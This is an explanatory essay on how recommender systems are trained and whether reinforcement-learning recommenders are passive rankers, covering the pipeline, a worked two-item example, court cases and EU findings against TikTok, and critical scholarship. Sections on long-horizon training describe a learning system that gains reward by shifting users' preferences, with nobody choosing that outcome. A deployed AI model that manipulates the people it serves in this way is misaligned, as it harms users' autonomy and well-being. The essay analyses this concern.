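# Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning: passive ranking or goal-directed optimization?

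## What recommender systems do and how they are trained

A recommender system selects and orders items, such as videos, posts, songs or products, for each of its users. Recommenders now account for much of what people see online. Cristos Goodrow, who had spent more than a decade building YouTube's recommender, wrote for the company in 2021 that recommendations bring in more viewing there than search or channel subscriptions do. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that platforms have almost complete control over what they recommend because recommenders, unlike search engines, don't have to respond to a user's query.

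The companies that run these systems care about revenue and about retention, meaning whether and how soon a user comes back. Neither is much help in choosing which post to show someone, because nobody can trace a user's return next month to a post shown today. Companies therefore use engagement as a proxy. Engagement is any measure based on users' moment-to-moment actions, such as clicks, likes and watch time. Narayanan says its main advantage is that it provides feedback on every item.

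Most recommenders learn to predict engagement. Since about 2018 some companies have also used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own choices, sometimes over hours or days. People disagree about whether such a system is still only a ranking tool, and much of the disagreement is about how its parts work.

### The pipeline

A large service may hold billions of items and has a fraction of a second to fill a screen. It cannot run its best model on every item, so it narrows the candidates in stages. *TGR* (2026) reports that the industry has shared this staged design for a decade. Some companies now replace one or all of the stages with generative models, which are the subject of that paper.

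The first step is candidate generation, in which a method that needs little computation picks a few hundred or a few thousand plausible items from the full catalog. X (formerly Twitter) published the code for its feed in January 2026, as PPC Land reported, and the notes to the May 2026 version describe how X generates candidates. One component collects recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another searches everyone else's posts, using one neural network to turn the user's history of likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers and a second to turn each post into another. It then retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's.

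Ranking follows, with a heavier model and a much shorter list. In its *Facebook Video AI system*, Meta puts the numbers at about 1,000 videos after the first cut, of which the system scores the top 200. What the ranking model produces is a set of forecasts. X's model estimates the chance of fifteen separate actions for each post, among them a like, a reply, a share, a block and a report, and the software adds them up:

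score = Σ (weight of action × predicted chance of action)

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. Changing the weights can change the ranking even when the model's predictions stay the same. In an invented example, a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −100. A calm post with predicted chances of 10%, 1% and 0.05% scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. A quarrelsome post with chances of 8%, 4% and 0.2% scores 0.08 + 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.28 and ranks higher. If a reply counts only 2, the calm post wins, 0.07 to −0.04. Narayanan reports that people at Facebook set such weights by hand in the formula the company introduced in 2018. X's formula may already have changed, since Elon Musk announced two changes to it in October 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*.

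After scoring, services make final adjustments to the ranking. Sorting by score alone would fill a feed with one or two favorite authors, so X lowers the score of an author who appears repeatedly. Services also use this stage to pursue aims that the engagement forecasts leave out; *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists diversity, fairness and monetization. Meta applies what it calls integrity processes to problematic content, and YouTube demotes videos that come close to breaking its rules.

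Before releasing a new version of any part of a recommender system to everyone, the company usually runs an A/B test, which gives the new version to a random group of users and compares them with another group still on the old one. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes YouTube's two-stage system. A passage from the paper, quoted in Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017), gives the ranking objective as "a simple function of expected watch time per impression", which engineers kept adjusting based on live A/B tests. An impression is one appearance of an item on a user's screen. The ranking objective therefore applies to single impressions, while the test can measure anything the two groups do in the following days or weeks, including whether they come back.

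### From co-purchases to watch time

Amazon deployed the first widely known large-scale recommender in the late 1990s. It used collaborative filtering, which predicts one customer's preferences from the behavior of others. Amazon's engineers compared products rather than customers, because finding customers with similar histories would have meant searching the whole customer base during a single visit. They measured how much likelier buyers of product A were to buy product B than the average customer was, because simply counting how often A's buyers also bought B would have put bestsellers such as Harry Potter at the top of every list. It took years to find a flaw in this measure. People who buy a great deal are more likely to buy any given product, so the formula linked products that had only heavy buyers in common. Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's recommendation algorithm* reports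 that correcting this flaw brought a large improvement.

In 2006 Netflix released 100 million film ratings by half a million of its users and offered a million dollars for the best improvement on its own predictions of how many stars, from one to five, a person would give a film. Matrix factorization became the leading method in the contest. It assigns every user and every film a short list of numbers, chosen so that multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results comes as close as possible to the known ratings. One number might turn out to track how funny a film is and, in a user's list, how much that user likes funny films, though the method is given only the ratings. It can then predict a rating for any user and film.

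People don't always watch the films they would rate highly. An Amazon team found this out after 2014, when it built a neural network for Prime Video and trained it to fill in the missing entries in a table of customers and films. The network performed worse than a list of the most popular recent titles. The team then sorted the data by date and trained the network to predict what customers would watch in the next two weeks. The retrained network beat the list of popular titles, and beat Amazon's older collaborative filtering by two to one.

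YouTube had by then changed its own target from clicks to watch time. In 2008 its home page showed everyone the most popular videos. A few years later it had a learning system that maximized clicks. Views soared, but Business Insider reported that the team came to see the system as a "machine-learning monster". Titles and thumbnails promised things that the videos did not contain, and viewers hopped from one video to the next. YouTube (2012) announced on September 6 of that year, in *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, that suggestions would now favor videos that increased viewing time, "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter". It told creators that it was optimizing for how a video contributes to a longer session. Goodrow recalled that views fell by 20% at once, while time spent watching rose. The company later added surveys, and a model that predicts how each viewer would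 have answered them, because people sometimes regret what they stayed up to watch.

The 2012 post matters to the dispute over reinforcement learning because it shows that YouTube had a goal beyond the next click well before it used that method. But this goal was separate from how YouTube trained its system. The company wanted longer sessions, yet four years later its ranker still scored videos one impression at a time.

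ByteDance launched TikTok in 2016 as a product built around its recommender. Earlier social networks had mostly shown people posts from accounts they followed. TikTok's "For You" page, where users spend almost all their time, selects videos by predicted interest, and whether someone watched a video to the end is a strong signal. Facebook and Instagram have since moved toward this approach.

### Three ways to train

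Supervised learning fits a model to past examples whose answers are known. For YouTube's 2016 ranker, each example was a video that had appeared on somebody's screen, and the answer was whether that person clicked and how long they watched. The ranker combined the two with weighted logistic regression, according to a blog digest that shares the paper's title, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016). Ordinary logistic regression estimates the odds of a click, which is the number of clicks divided by the number of non-clicks. Weighting each click by the seconds watched turns the odds into seconds watched per non-click. Suppose 100 people see a video on their home pages, and 4 of them click and watch for 300 seconds each. The weighted odds are 1,200/96, or 12.5, close to the true average of 12 seconds per impression. Such a model learns to forecast, and a separate rule chooses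 what to show, usually by sorting on the forecast. Training doesn't measure how that choice affects the viewer afterward unless engineers include some later behavior in what the model has to predict, as they sometimes do. For example, Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a document updated in June 2026, includes a forecast of how likely a user is to keep watching reels after opening one.

A contextual bandit observes a context (who the user is, the time of day, what they have just watched), picks an item, and learns from the reward it receives, such as a click. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of machines learns the payout only of those he plays. The system likewise finds out nothing about the items it did not show, so it must sometimes show items whose rewards are uncertain. This practice is called exploration, and TikTok is known for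 it. The mathematical model assumes that earlier choices do not affect later contexts.

Full reinforcement learning puts that link in. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*, set out the standard version. The state is the sequence of items that the user has interacted with so far. An action is the recommendation of an item. The user's response, perhaps a skip, a click or a purchase, yields a reward and moves the system to a new state, with probabilities that depend on both the old state and the action. A policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that maps states to actions. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum

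G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where each R is the reward at one step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the learner is myopic. With γ = 0.9 a click ten steps after the current one still counts for about a third of a click now, which makes the learner long-horizon. Lin and colleagues left bandits out of their survey as something different from full reinforcement learning. They found few papers that applied the full method to recommendation before 2018 and a growing number after, and YouTube is among the companies that have put it into service.

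In this scheme the user is the environment. The state is a list of past items with no entry for what the user wants, and the learner does not need one. If certain histories lead to more clicks later, training will favor the actions that produce those histories, whether the user has come to want something new or the system has found out what the user already liked.

### Two items

A small example shows what the difference in training does. A service can recommend item A or item B at each step. Users click A with chance 0.5 every time. They click B with chance 0.3 the first time they see it and 0.7 ever after, because seeing it changes them. The expected number of clicks depends on how far ahead one counts:

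| What counts | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| The next step only | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Two steps | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Five steps | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Endless steps, γ = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Endless steps, γ = 0.9 | 5.0 | 6.6 |

Showing B loses 0.2 of a click the first time and gains 0.2 each time after that. Over infinitely many steps, the discounted gains add up to 0.2 × (γ + γ² + …) = 0.2 × γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds the initial loss whenever γ is greater than 0.5.

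A supervised model with good data on both items predicts 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B for a new user, so a rule that ranks by prediction shows A. A contextual bandit whose input includes whether the user has already seen B also shows A to new users. But it keeps showing B to anyone who saw it during exploration, because for them B's 0.7 beats A's 0.5. Its training doesn't reward it for causing the same change in other users. A reinforcement learner with γ = 0.9 and enough experience of both items shows B to everyone from the start.

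The arithmetic doesn't measure whether B is good for anyone. B could be a language course that becomes enjoyable after a dull first lesson, or a channel that makes people angrier and more eager to keep watching it. The example also assumes that the change exists, is permanent and shows up clearly in the data, none of which is certain in a real service.

People disagree about how real recommenders relate to cases like B. One view is that they are tools that predict and sort. Narayanan, who does not think they are harmless, argues that they are largely limited to finding patterns in behavioral data, and that the harms people blame on them emerge from the interaction between software and users. Critical scholars, who study technology as a form of power, attribute the purpose to the companies, which chose to count clicks or hours. In their view, the result is a trap whatever algorithm it uses.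 Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, focus on the learning system. They are concerned that a system trained over a long enough horizon does better by changing its users, a case of what some of them call auto-induced distributional shift, and that this can happen even if nobody at the company chose it. A single service can offer some support for all three views, since its pipeline may combine a supervised ranker, a candidate generator trained by reinforcement learning, and a team that keeps whichever version wins the A/B test.

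## The case that recommenders only predict and sort

The view that a recommender only predicts what people will click on and ranks items by those predictions has a technical version and a legal one. Narayanan's 2023 essay is the clearest statement of the technical version. The legal version comes from US lawsuits over what feeds recommend, above all a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court treated recommendation algorithms as part of a platform's infrastructure. Engineers and judges mean different things by "passive," so evidence against one version may not weaken the other.

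### What similar users did

Narayanan writes in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that almost every social media platform ranks posts mainly by how likely the user is to engage with them. In his account, the prediction comes down to how similar users engaged with similar posts. Users can be similar because they follow the same accounts or speak the same language, but mostly because they have reacted to the same things. Posts are similar if they share a topic or if the same people reacted to them. Past behavior matters most because there is so much of it. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, skipping half of the 20-second videos, leaves a record of more than half a million videos.

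This method needs no theory of human psychology. Social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, but Narayanan says their expertise goes into the design of the apps' interfaces, and that very little human insight goes into the choice of posts. He gives the example of ads that feature earwax and toenail fungus. Click counts can explain these ads without anyone setting out to disgust people. Hardly anyone clicks on any ad, so if one person in a thousand clicks on the fungus out of morbid curiosity, the ad system records a success and leaves out everyone who was disgusted.

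Recommenders are also poor at predicting whether a particular person will engage with a particular post. On most platforms, the chance that a user engages with a recommended post is below 1%, and on TikTok it is a little over 5%. Narayanan doesn't blame the algorithms, because people "are just not that predictable". But engagement here must mean something more deliberate than watching, since his own calculation for TikTok assumes that the user watches half of the videos. The 5% therefore understates how often the feed holds someone's attention, which it measures with every swipe.

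Narayanan thinks these systems are most powerful, and sometimes dangerous, in the aggregate. An algorithm that usually mispredicts what one viewer will like can still correctly predict which of two videos a million viewers will prefer. Small differences in engagement also compound, so a post that is 10% more engaging than another by the same creator may reach a hundred times as many people. Journalists, scientists and restaurants come to depend on a ranking that doesn't reflect their own standards of quality, and Narayanan believes this weakens the institutions they belong to.

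The companies' own choices matter too, and his main example is Facebook. The formula Facebook introduced in 2018 gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like, with the stated goal of showing people more from friends and family. In 2019 the company realized that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5. It kept the weight of comments high, which probably helped divisive posts. Facebook also used surveys to train a model to spot posts that were "bad for the world". The model worked, but people opened the app less often, so the company deployed a weaker one.

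Narayanan says that engineers have very little control over what their algorithms do, but he still blames company choices because, he explains, the engineers gave that control up. They wanted the system to be neutral toward all content that didn't break or nearly break the rules, and they relied on the data to learn what users wanted. That left them with a few weights to adjust in a system whose behavior depends on billions of reactions.

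Narayanan defends recommendation itself in a section of the essay titled "Algorithms are Not the Enemy". He thinks critics who propose a return to chronological feeds are confusing recommendation in general with engagement optimization, the only kind users have experienced. By 2016 Instagram's users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds, so something had to decide which 30% they saw. Sorting by date is also an algorithm, and it too favors some people over others. If he is right, the problem is what companies have the software predict, which they could change.

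Narayanan never mentions reinforcement learning in the text of his essay, and he mentions contextual bandits only once, as a way to automate A/B tests. The omission matters because his explanation of why platforms pursue engagement depends on the claim that there is no good way to connect one recommendation to its long-term effect, and long-horizon training tries to make that connection. He also gives evidence that companies can measure delayed effects if they wait. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year. He remarks in passing that showing people unfamiliar content as exploration may "perhaps influence the user to acquire new interests", but he doesn't say what would happen if a system's training rewarded such preference shifts.

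### What the courts decided

The Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) concerned a 2017 ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub. According to Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of one of the 39 people killed sued Facebook, Twitter and Google. They alleged that the companies were liable for helping terrorists because they had knowingly let ISIS use their platforms and recommendation algorithms to recruit and spread propaganda. The justices unanimously rejected the claim. In a passage quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Twitter v. Taamneh*, Justice Clarence Thomas called the algorithms "merely part of that infrastructure" and compared the companies to phone providers, whom nobody would normally accuse of abetting a drug deal arranged by phone. He wrote that the algorithms "appear agnostic as to the nature of the content" and that once they were running,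 the companies "at most allegedly stood back and watched". The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Are Social Media Algorithms “Passive Nonfeasance”?* quotes that last line to criticize the decision.

This is a strong argument on the question before the Court, because aiding and abetting a crime requires helping with that crime, and software that treats ISIS videos and cooking videos alike gives ISIS no special help. But the Court described the algorithms as the plaintiffs had presented them, before any trial, so no one had established how they worked. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson warned in a concurrence that cases with "different allegations and different records may lead to different conclusions" (quoted in Howe, 2023, *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content*). Carrier Management (2023) pointed out within days of the ruling that companies might still cite the "agnostic" line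 against lawsuits over addiction and self-harm among adolescents.

Platform companies do not always want to be seen as passive. A commentary in Lawfare observed that the Court's language suited the argument that platforms are common carriers, like phone companies, which a state may require to carry everyone's speech. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 to limit how platforms moderate and arrange posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), which concerned those laws, the Supreme Court majority described a feed of other people's posts as the platform's own expression, which the First Amendment protects. Thomas, who wrote the *Taamneh* opinion, complained in another case that platforms accept full responsibility for their websites when it brings constitutional protection and disclaim it when it could bring liability.

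The digital-rights group EFF notes that the *Moody* Court looked only at Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's home page. The majority did not rule on algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online" and give people what they seem to want, "without any regard to independent content standards" (quoted in JD Supra's *Online Speech Showdown*). Such algorithms are very close to what Narayanan describes as the core of almost every platform. The better his account fits a given feed, the harder it is for the company to claim that the ranking is its speech. Real feeds are mixtures, since the same companies also demote some posts under their own rules.

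In *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024), the Third Circuit applied the reasoning of *Moody* against a platform. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after imitating a "Blackout Challenge" video, which urged viewers to choke themselves until they passed out. Her mother sued, alleging that TikTok's algorithm had put the video on Nylah's For You page. A district court dismissed the suit under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what other people post. The Third Circuit revived it. The majority reasoned that if arranging a feed is the platform's own speech under the First Amendment, it is also the platform's own speech under Section 230, which protects only information that someone else provides. The judges added that TikTok might have looked more like a repository if Nylah had found the video by searching.

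The judges did not have to settle the question *Moody* left open, about algorithms that respond solely to users' behavior, because TikTok had conceded that the algorithm in the complaint was not one of them. Judge Paul Matey reached much the same result by reading Section 230 as covering the hosting of videos, but not the targeted recommendation of videos that a company knows could be harmful. The majority acknowledged that its ruling might depart from other appeals courts' decisions from before *Moody*. Critics quoted in MediaPost's *Court Narrows Section 230, Revives Suit Against TikTok Over Algorithms* objected that every service has to curate by algorithm, so none would keep the protection.

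*Anderson* undercuts the idea that a company passively watches its feed run. It has little bearing on the technical claim that recommenders only predict and sort, because the judges were asking whose speech a feed is. Even a feed that only predicted and sorted could be the company's speech, just as a newspaper that ordered its letters by predicted popularity would still be printing them.

### The feed on trial in 2026

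By 2026, plaintiffs and regulators were targeting the design of the services more than any particular post. A Los Angeles jury found that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). The jury also found Google's YouTube liable. The plaintiff, a young woman, says she became addicted to the companies' services as a child. The award was $6 million (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July, and YouTube followed within days (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

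The verdict weakens the legal version of the argument, since the jurors held the companies responsible for what their design did to a user. But it provides little evidence about how the ranking software works. Endless scrolling, automatic play and notifications can make a service addictive even if its model only predicts the next click, and a jury can find a company liable without deciding how that model learned.

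European regulators have come closer to addressing the ranking itself. Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act require very large platforms to assess the risks that their recommender systems create and to take effective measures against them. The European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok in February, July and November 2026 (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The February findings concerned addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalized recommender (European Commission, 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*). The Commission thought that the constant reward of new videos could put people into "autopilot mode". The changes it had in mind included disabling infinite scroll, adding effective screen-time breaks and adapting the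 recommender (SCL, *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*). TikTok called the Commission's findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The July findings concerned the protection of minors.

The European Commission's preliminary findings of November 6 were about TikTok's For You feed. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, which can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Officials told reporters this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommender of a major platform, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026). Their investigators analyzed about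 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose legal videos that followed TikTok's own rules, on themes such as "what I eat in a day", because they believe the harm comes from repetition. One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

Checking the forecasts one post at a time will miss harm that comes from a sequence of posts. But a ranker that considers only the next video can still produce a harmful sequence if it predicts that someone who has just watched a sad video to the end will watch another. The Commission's findings are therefore compatible with Narayanan's account of the software. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reported that regulators want TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and to give more weight to users' explicit preferences. Narayanan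 similarly complains that feeds built on swipes and viewing time cater to impulses people may later regret.

Martin also mentions a case that fits poorly with the idea of a company that only observes its users. Chase Nasca was 16 when he took his own life in February 2022, after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. An internal TikTok review, which Bloomberg reported on, showed that he was in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Although the review doesn't show that the changes would have saved him, it shows that TikTok was experimenting with repeated exposure and deciding who got which version of the feed.

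TikTok calls the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate". It can still respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of annual revenue. The Commission has also proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children.

### What a long horizon would change

Much of Narayanan's account would hold for a recommender trained on a reward that adds up a user's responses over several days. Such a system still looks for patterns in records of behavior, and it may still predict and sort. One common approach is to estimate the total reward that will follow from showing each item now, then rank the items by that estimate.

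The model now learns how similar users behaved in the days after they saw a similar post, so if the post changed them, the forecast includes that change. In the example of the two items, ranking by the next click puts A first for a new user, while ranking by clicks over a long horizon puts B first because B changes the user. Narayanan would have to concede that "predicting and sorting" can describe a system that selects posts for their effects on people.

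He would also have to take less comfort in those low engagement rates. If one version of a feed brought 50.5% of its users back the next day and another brought back 50%, nobody could tell from one person's behavior which version they had. But with a million users on each, the better version would bring back about 5,000 more people, while chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 700. Training also averages over many users, so it can find a small push that works on a population even though individuals remain unpredictable. Whether companies have enough good data to do this over long periods, and what share of systems they train this way, are separate questions.

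A long-horizon policy would strengthen Narayanan's doubts about engineers' control. Facebook's staff could see that a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like, and could change the number. A long-horizon policy might favor posts that leave people more anxious and more likely to return, even though no weight in the system refers to anxiety. Engineers could shorten the horizon or choose another reward, but only after they noticed the problem. Narayanan's defense of recommendation itself would still hold, because a company could also use a long horizon to pursue lasting satisfaction, which he says Facebook's engagement formula could not measure.

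Long-horizon training would undermine the wording of the legal argument more than the results it supports. *Taamneh* might well be decided the same way, since a reward for return visits helps ISIS no more than it helps anyone else. But Thomas's opinion describes the algorithms as matching content with users who are more likely to view it, as if that likelihood were fixed beforehand. Long-horizon training can favor a video because it makes the user more likely to watch other videos later. A company that rewards its software for what users do next week, and keeps retraining it on the results, can hardly claim that it stood back and watched. Losing that defense would matter most in suits like the one in Los Angeles, where the plaintiff blames the service itself for harming her.

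The *Moody* reservation would also become harder to apply. It concerns feeds that give people the content they appear to want, and a long-horizon feed might respond only to users' behavior while also shaping what they want. The EU's case depends much less on the training method, because the Digital Services Act makes platforms answer for risks however they arise. The method matters more for the EU's proposed remedy, because if TikTok replaced viewing time with explicit preferences and then trained for those over a long horizon, the system could earn more reward by changing what users say they prefer.

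## The critical scholars' case: ranking, classification and traps

Since about 2010, scholars in media studies, anthropology and law have built a field called critical algorithm studies, which covers who gets seen online and how companies classify users. These scholars mostly describe platforms as pursuing goals, though they usually attribute the goals to the people who build the software. They rarely discuss whether a model predicts the next click or plans further ahead, and some later writers have nonetheless concluded that they saw platforms as passive.

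### Who gets seen

Gillespie (2014) began *The Relevance of Algorithms* with the fact that software now selects what counts as relevant, a selection he considered crucial to taking part in public life. He worried that people who talk through computers subject their conversation to the "procedural logics" of computing. A post's measured relevance depends on a procedure that somebody has to choose.

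Bucher (2012), in *Want to be on the top?*, had already examined one such procedure. Facebook's home page in 2011 offered two feeds, a default called Top News and another called Most Recent. The company used a formula known as EdgeRank to choose what went into Top News. An "edge" was any interaction with a post, such as a like or a comment, and each edge had a score:

edge score = affinity × weight × time decay

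Affinity was higher when the viewer often messaged the person who posted or looked at their profile. Weight depended on the kind of interaction, so a comment probably counted for more than a like. Time decay favored recent activity.

Bucher spent two months comparing Facebook's Top News and Most Recent feeds on her own account. On one day in April, Most Recent showed 280 posts and Top News showed 45 for the same hours, or 16%. Some of the 45 were items Facebook had generated, such as "X commented on Y's photo", so she estimated a post's real chance of appearing at about 12%. Posts less than three hours old had a 40% to 50% chance. In a separate sample of 42 items, only three of the posts from friends had no likes or comments. These figures come from one account, and Bucher knew that the formula had more parts than the three Facebook had made public.

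Bucher interpreted her results through the philosopher Michel Foucault's account of the Panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching and therefore behave as if one always is. She thought Facebook had reversed this, because its users feared that nobody would see them. She called this the "threat of invisibility". Facebook rewarded people who took part by showing their posts to others, whose likes made the posts still more visible. A fixed formula with three factors can change how people behave in this way once they know or guess what it rewards, even if the software learns nothing.

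But Bucher described algorithms as "fluid, adaptable and mutable". She thought EdgeRank's power lay in its relationship with users, whose activity kept changing what it showed.

Rieder, Matamoros-Fernández and Coromina (2018) took this further in *From ranking algorithms to ‘ranking cultures’*, a study of YouTube's search results, not its recommendations. They recorded the top 20 results for seven searches on contested subjects, among them "syria", "gamergate" and "trump", on each of 44 days in the summer of 2016. They scored the daily change in each list on a scale from 0 to 1, giving more weight to changes near the top. "Islam australia" averaged 0.02 and "trump" 0.8. Views, likes and comments explained little of the order. Channels native to YouTube regularly ranked above established news organizations, and creators adapted to the system. One man tagged a video about attitudes to Islam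 with "Orlando shooting" after the June 2016 attack on a gay nightclub there, and it reached third in the results for "islam".

Rieder and his co-authors coined the term "ranking cultures" because they thought the platform, the creators and the viewers produced these lists together. They also rejected the idea of a ranking algorithm as a stable link between inputs and outputs. On a platform like YouTube, they wrote, parameters are "constantly tested against a desired outcome and adapted according to user behaviour". For example, an algorithm might give a new video a good position and quickly drop it if it does badly, which is close to what engineers call exploration. They were describing how such techniques work in general, since 44 days of search results couldn't establish that YouTube worked this way. Still, a system like this isn't passive, because it tries things out and keeps what brings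 the desired outcome.

### What kind of person

Other critics looked at how companies sort the users themselves. *A New Algorithmic Identity* (Cheney-Lippold, 2011) studied marketing and analytics companies that infer people's identity from the websites they visit. Cheney-Lippold, quoted by The Society Pages, describes such identity categories as "inferred upon individuals". In Nautilus' *Google Thought I Was a Man* (2017), a writer describes looking up her Google advertising profile in 2012 and finding that the company had inferred the wrong gender.

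Foucault used "biopower" to mean the management of whole populations through statistics on matters such as birth and illness. Cheney-Lippold proposed "soft biopower" for the way companies build categories from people's browsing history and then use those categories to shape what those people encounter. On this view, even a wrong guess has effects, because the woman whom Google took for a man would have been shown advertisements for men.

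Recommenders often classify users without labels. Matrix factorization represents each user only as a list of numbers, and nobody has to name what users with similar numbers have in common. This makes the classification harder to contest. The writer in Nautilus could object to the word "male" because she saw it on a page, but a list of numbers would not have given her a word to object to.

### From predicted ratings to returning listeners

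The critic Nick Seaver, an anthropologist, did fieldwork with developers of music recommenders across the United States between 2011 and 2016. *Captivating algorithms* (Seaver, 2018) describes one of them, Mike, the chief scientist of a personalized radio company called Willow (both names are pseudonyms). Willow's software combined dozens of smaller algorithms to decide which song to play next, and it adjusted to listening styles, such as whether people skipped often or hardly touched the controls. It had no such data on new users, so in their first week it played them hits to get them to come back. "In the beginning, I'm just trying to get you hooked," Mike told Seaver.

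Seaver heard this kind of talk often, and he wanted to know how it had become normal. In the mid-1990s researchers had built recommenders to help people find their way through growing catalogs. They came to judge them by root mean square error, or RMSE, which measures how far predicted ratings fall from real ones:

RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

If a system predicts 4, 3 and 5 stars for three films and the user gives them 5, 3 and 3, the errors are 1, 0 and 2. Their squares average 5/3, and the square root of that average, the RMSE, is about 1.3. Netflix offered a million dollars for a 10% reduction in RMSE and paid the prize in 2009, but it never used the winning algorithm. The algorithm was unwieldy, and Netflix had meanwhile moved from mailing DVDs to streaming video, where it needed subscribers to stay.

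Researchers were losing faith in RMSE too. Improvements became harder to find, and one explanation was that people rate inconsistently. If someone gives a film 3 stars one day and 4 the next, no model can predict those ratings with an average error below half a star. Surveys also showed that beyond a certain point a lower RMSE did not make users more satisfied. At a 2014 conference, Seaver watched Netflix's head of algorithm engineering show a slide with a huge "RMSE" crossed out.

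Streaming services could replace it with their logs, which recorded every song a listener skipped or repeated and every video abandoned halfway. Developers treated these records as ratings, and as more truthful than the stars people gave when asked. Seaver traces this attitude to behaviorism, the school of psychology that studies what people do and sets aside what they say about it. Netflix's engineers wrote in 2012 that they now measured enjoyment by how much members watched and how long they kept paying.

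Seaver calls the new measures "captivation metrics". They cover both engagement and retention, and include the number of people who use a service each day and the length of a visit. RMSE compares predicted and real ratings at fixed points, while a captivation metric measures a person's behavior over time. The metrics also eased a conflict inside the companies. Developers wanted to help listeners and managers wanted to keep them, and both could get what they wanted if staying counted as a sign of satisfaction. Mike could say both that he worked in his listeners' interest and that he wanted them addicted.

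The fieldwork is good evidence of what developers wanted and how their companies judged them. It can't settle whether the listeners really were hooked, and the developers all worked on music in one country. A company can also judge a recommender by retention without training it on return visits.

### The trap

Seaver took the language of hooks and capture literally and drew on anthropological writing about animal traps. He had already proposed the comparison in a talk announced in Data & Society's *Databite No. 33* (2015), as a response to what the researcher Kate Crawford called a "metaphor gap" in criticism of algorithms.

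Otis Mason, a curator at the Smithsonian, surveyed the traps of indigenous Americans in 1900. He defined a trap as an invention for "inducing animals to commit incarceration, self-arrest, or suicide". In his account, a hunter has to know what each species eats, what it likes and where it is weak, and builds this knowledge into the device. One trap he describes works only if a bear crouches between the logs and pulls the trigger itself. Almost a century later, the anthropologist Alfred Gell added that a trap works over time, like the plot of a story, starting when the animal becomes curious.

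A trap therefore contains a model of its prey. In *The Humans and Algorithms of Music Recommendation*, a review of Seaver's later book *Computing Taste*, Pleasants (2024) calls this the key insight because it explains why developers need to model their users, including the different kinds they might have. Willow's software, for example, distinguished people who skip from people who never touch the controls.

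The comparison also lets Seaver avoid the argument over whether users are persuaded or coerced, which he considers unproductive. BJ Fogg, who founded Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab in 1998, defines persuasion as noncoercive. If an app only persuades, its makers can say that users chose to open it. Critics reply that the users had no real choice. Seaver thinks most of these technologies fall somewhere in between, like a trap that catches a bear only after the bear walks in and pulls the trigger itself.

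Seaver then extends the idea of a trap to whole environments. Hunters in the Kalahari plant bushes that steer game toward their snares, and Seaver calls infrastructure "a trap in slow motion". As recommendation spreads to everything a service displays, he argues, people live inside it, where they are known and open to manipulation but also provided for. He doubts that anyone can escape all such structures, so he asks how people might recapture them for better purposes. By the time of his book he was comparing music services to reindeer herding, in which the herder wants the animals alive, close by and more numerous. Pleasants quotes him as calling this "pastoral enclosure".

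This account involves people at every point. In an interview with Gupta in *The Tensions of Tech*, Seaver recalls a developer who described his recommender as "human all the way down" because it ran on data that users had generated. Seaver takes much the same view, because people decided which data to use and how much error to accept, and people can change the system or turn it off.

### Behavior modification

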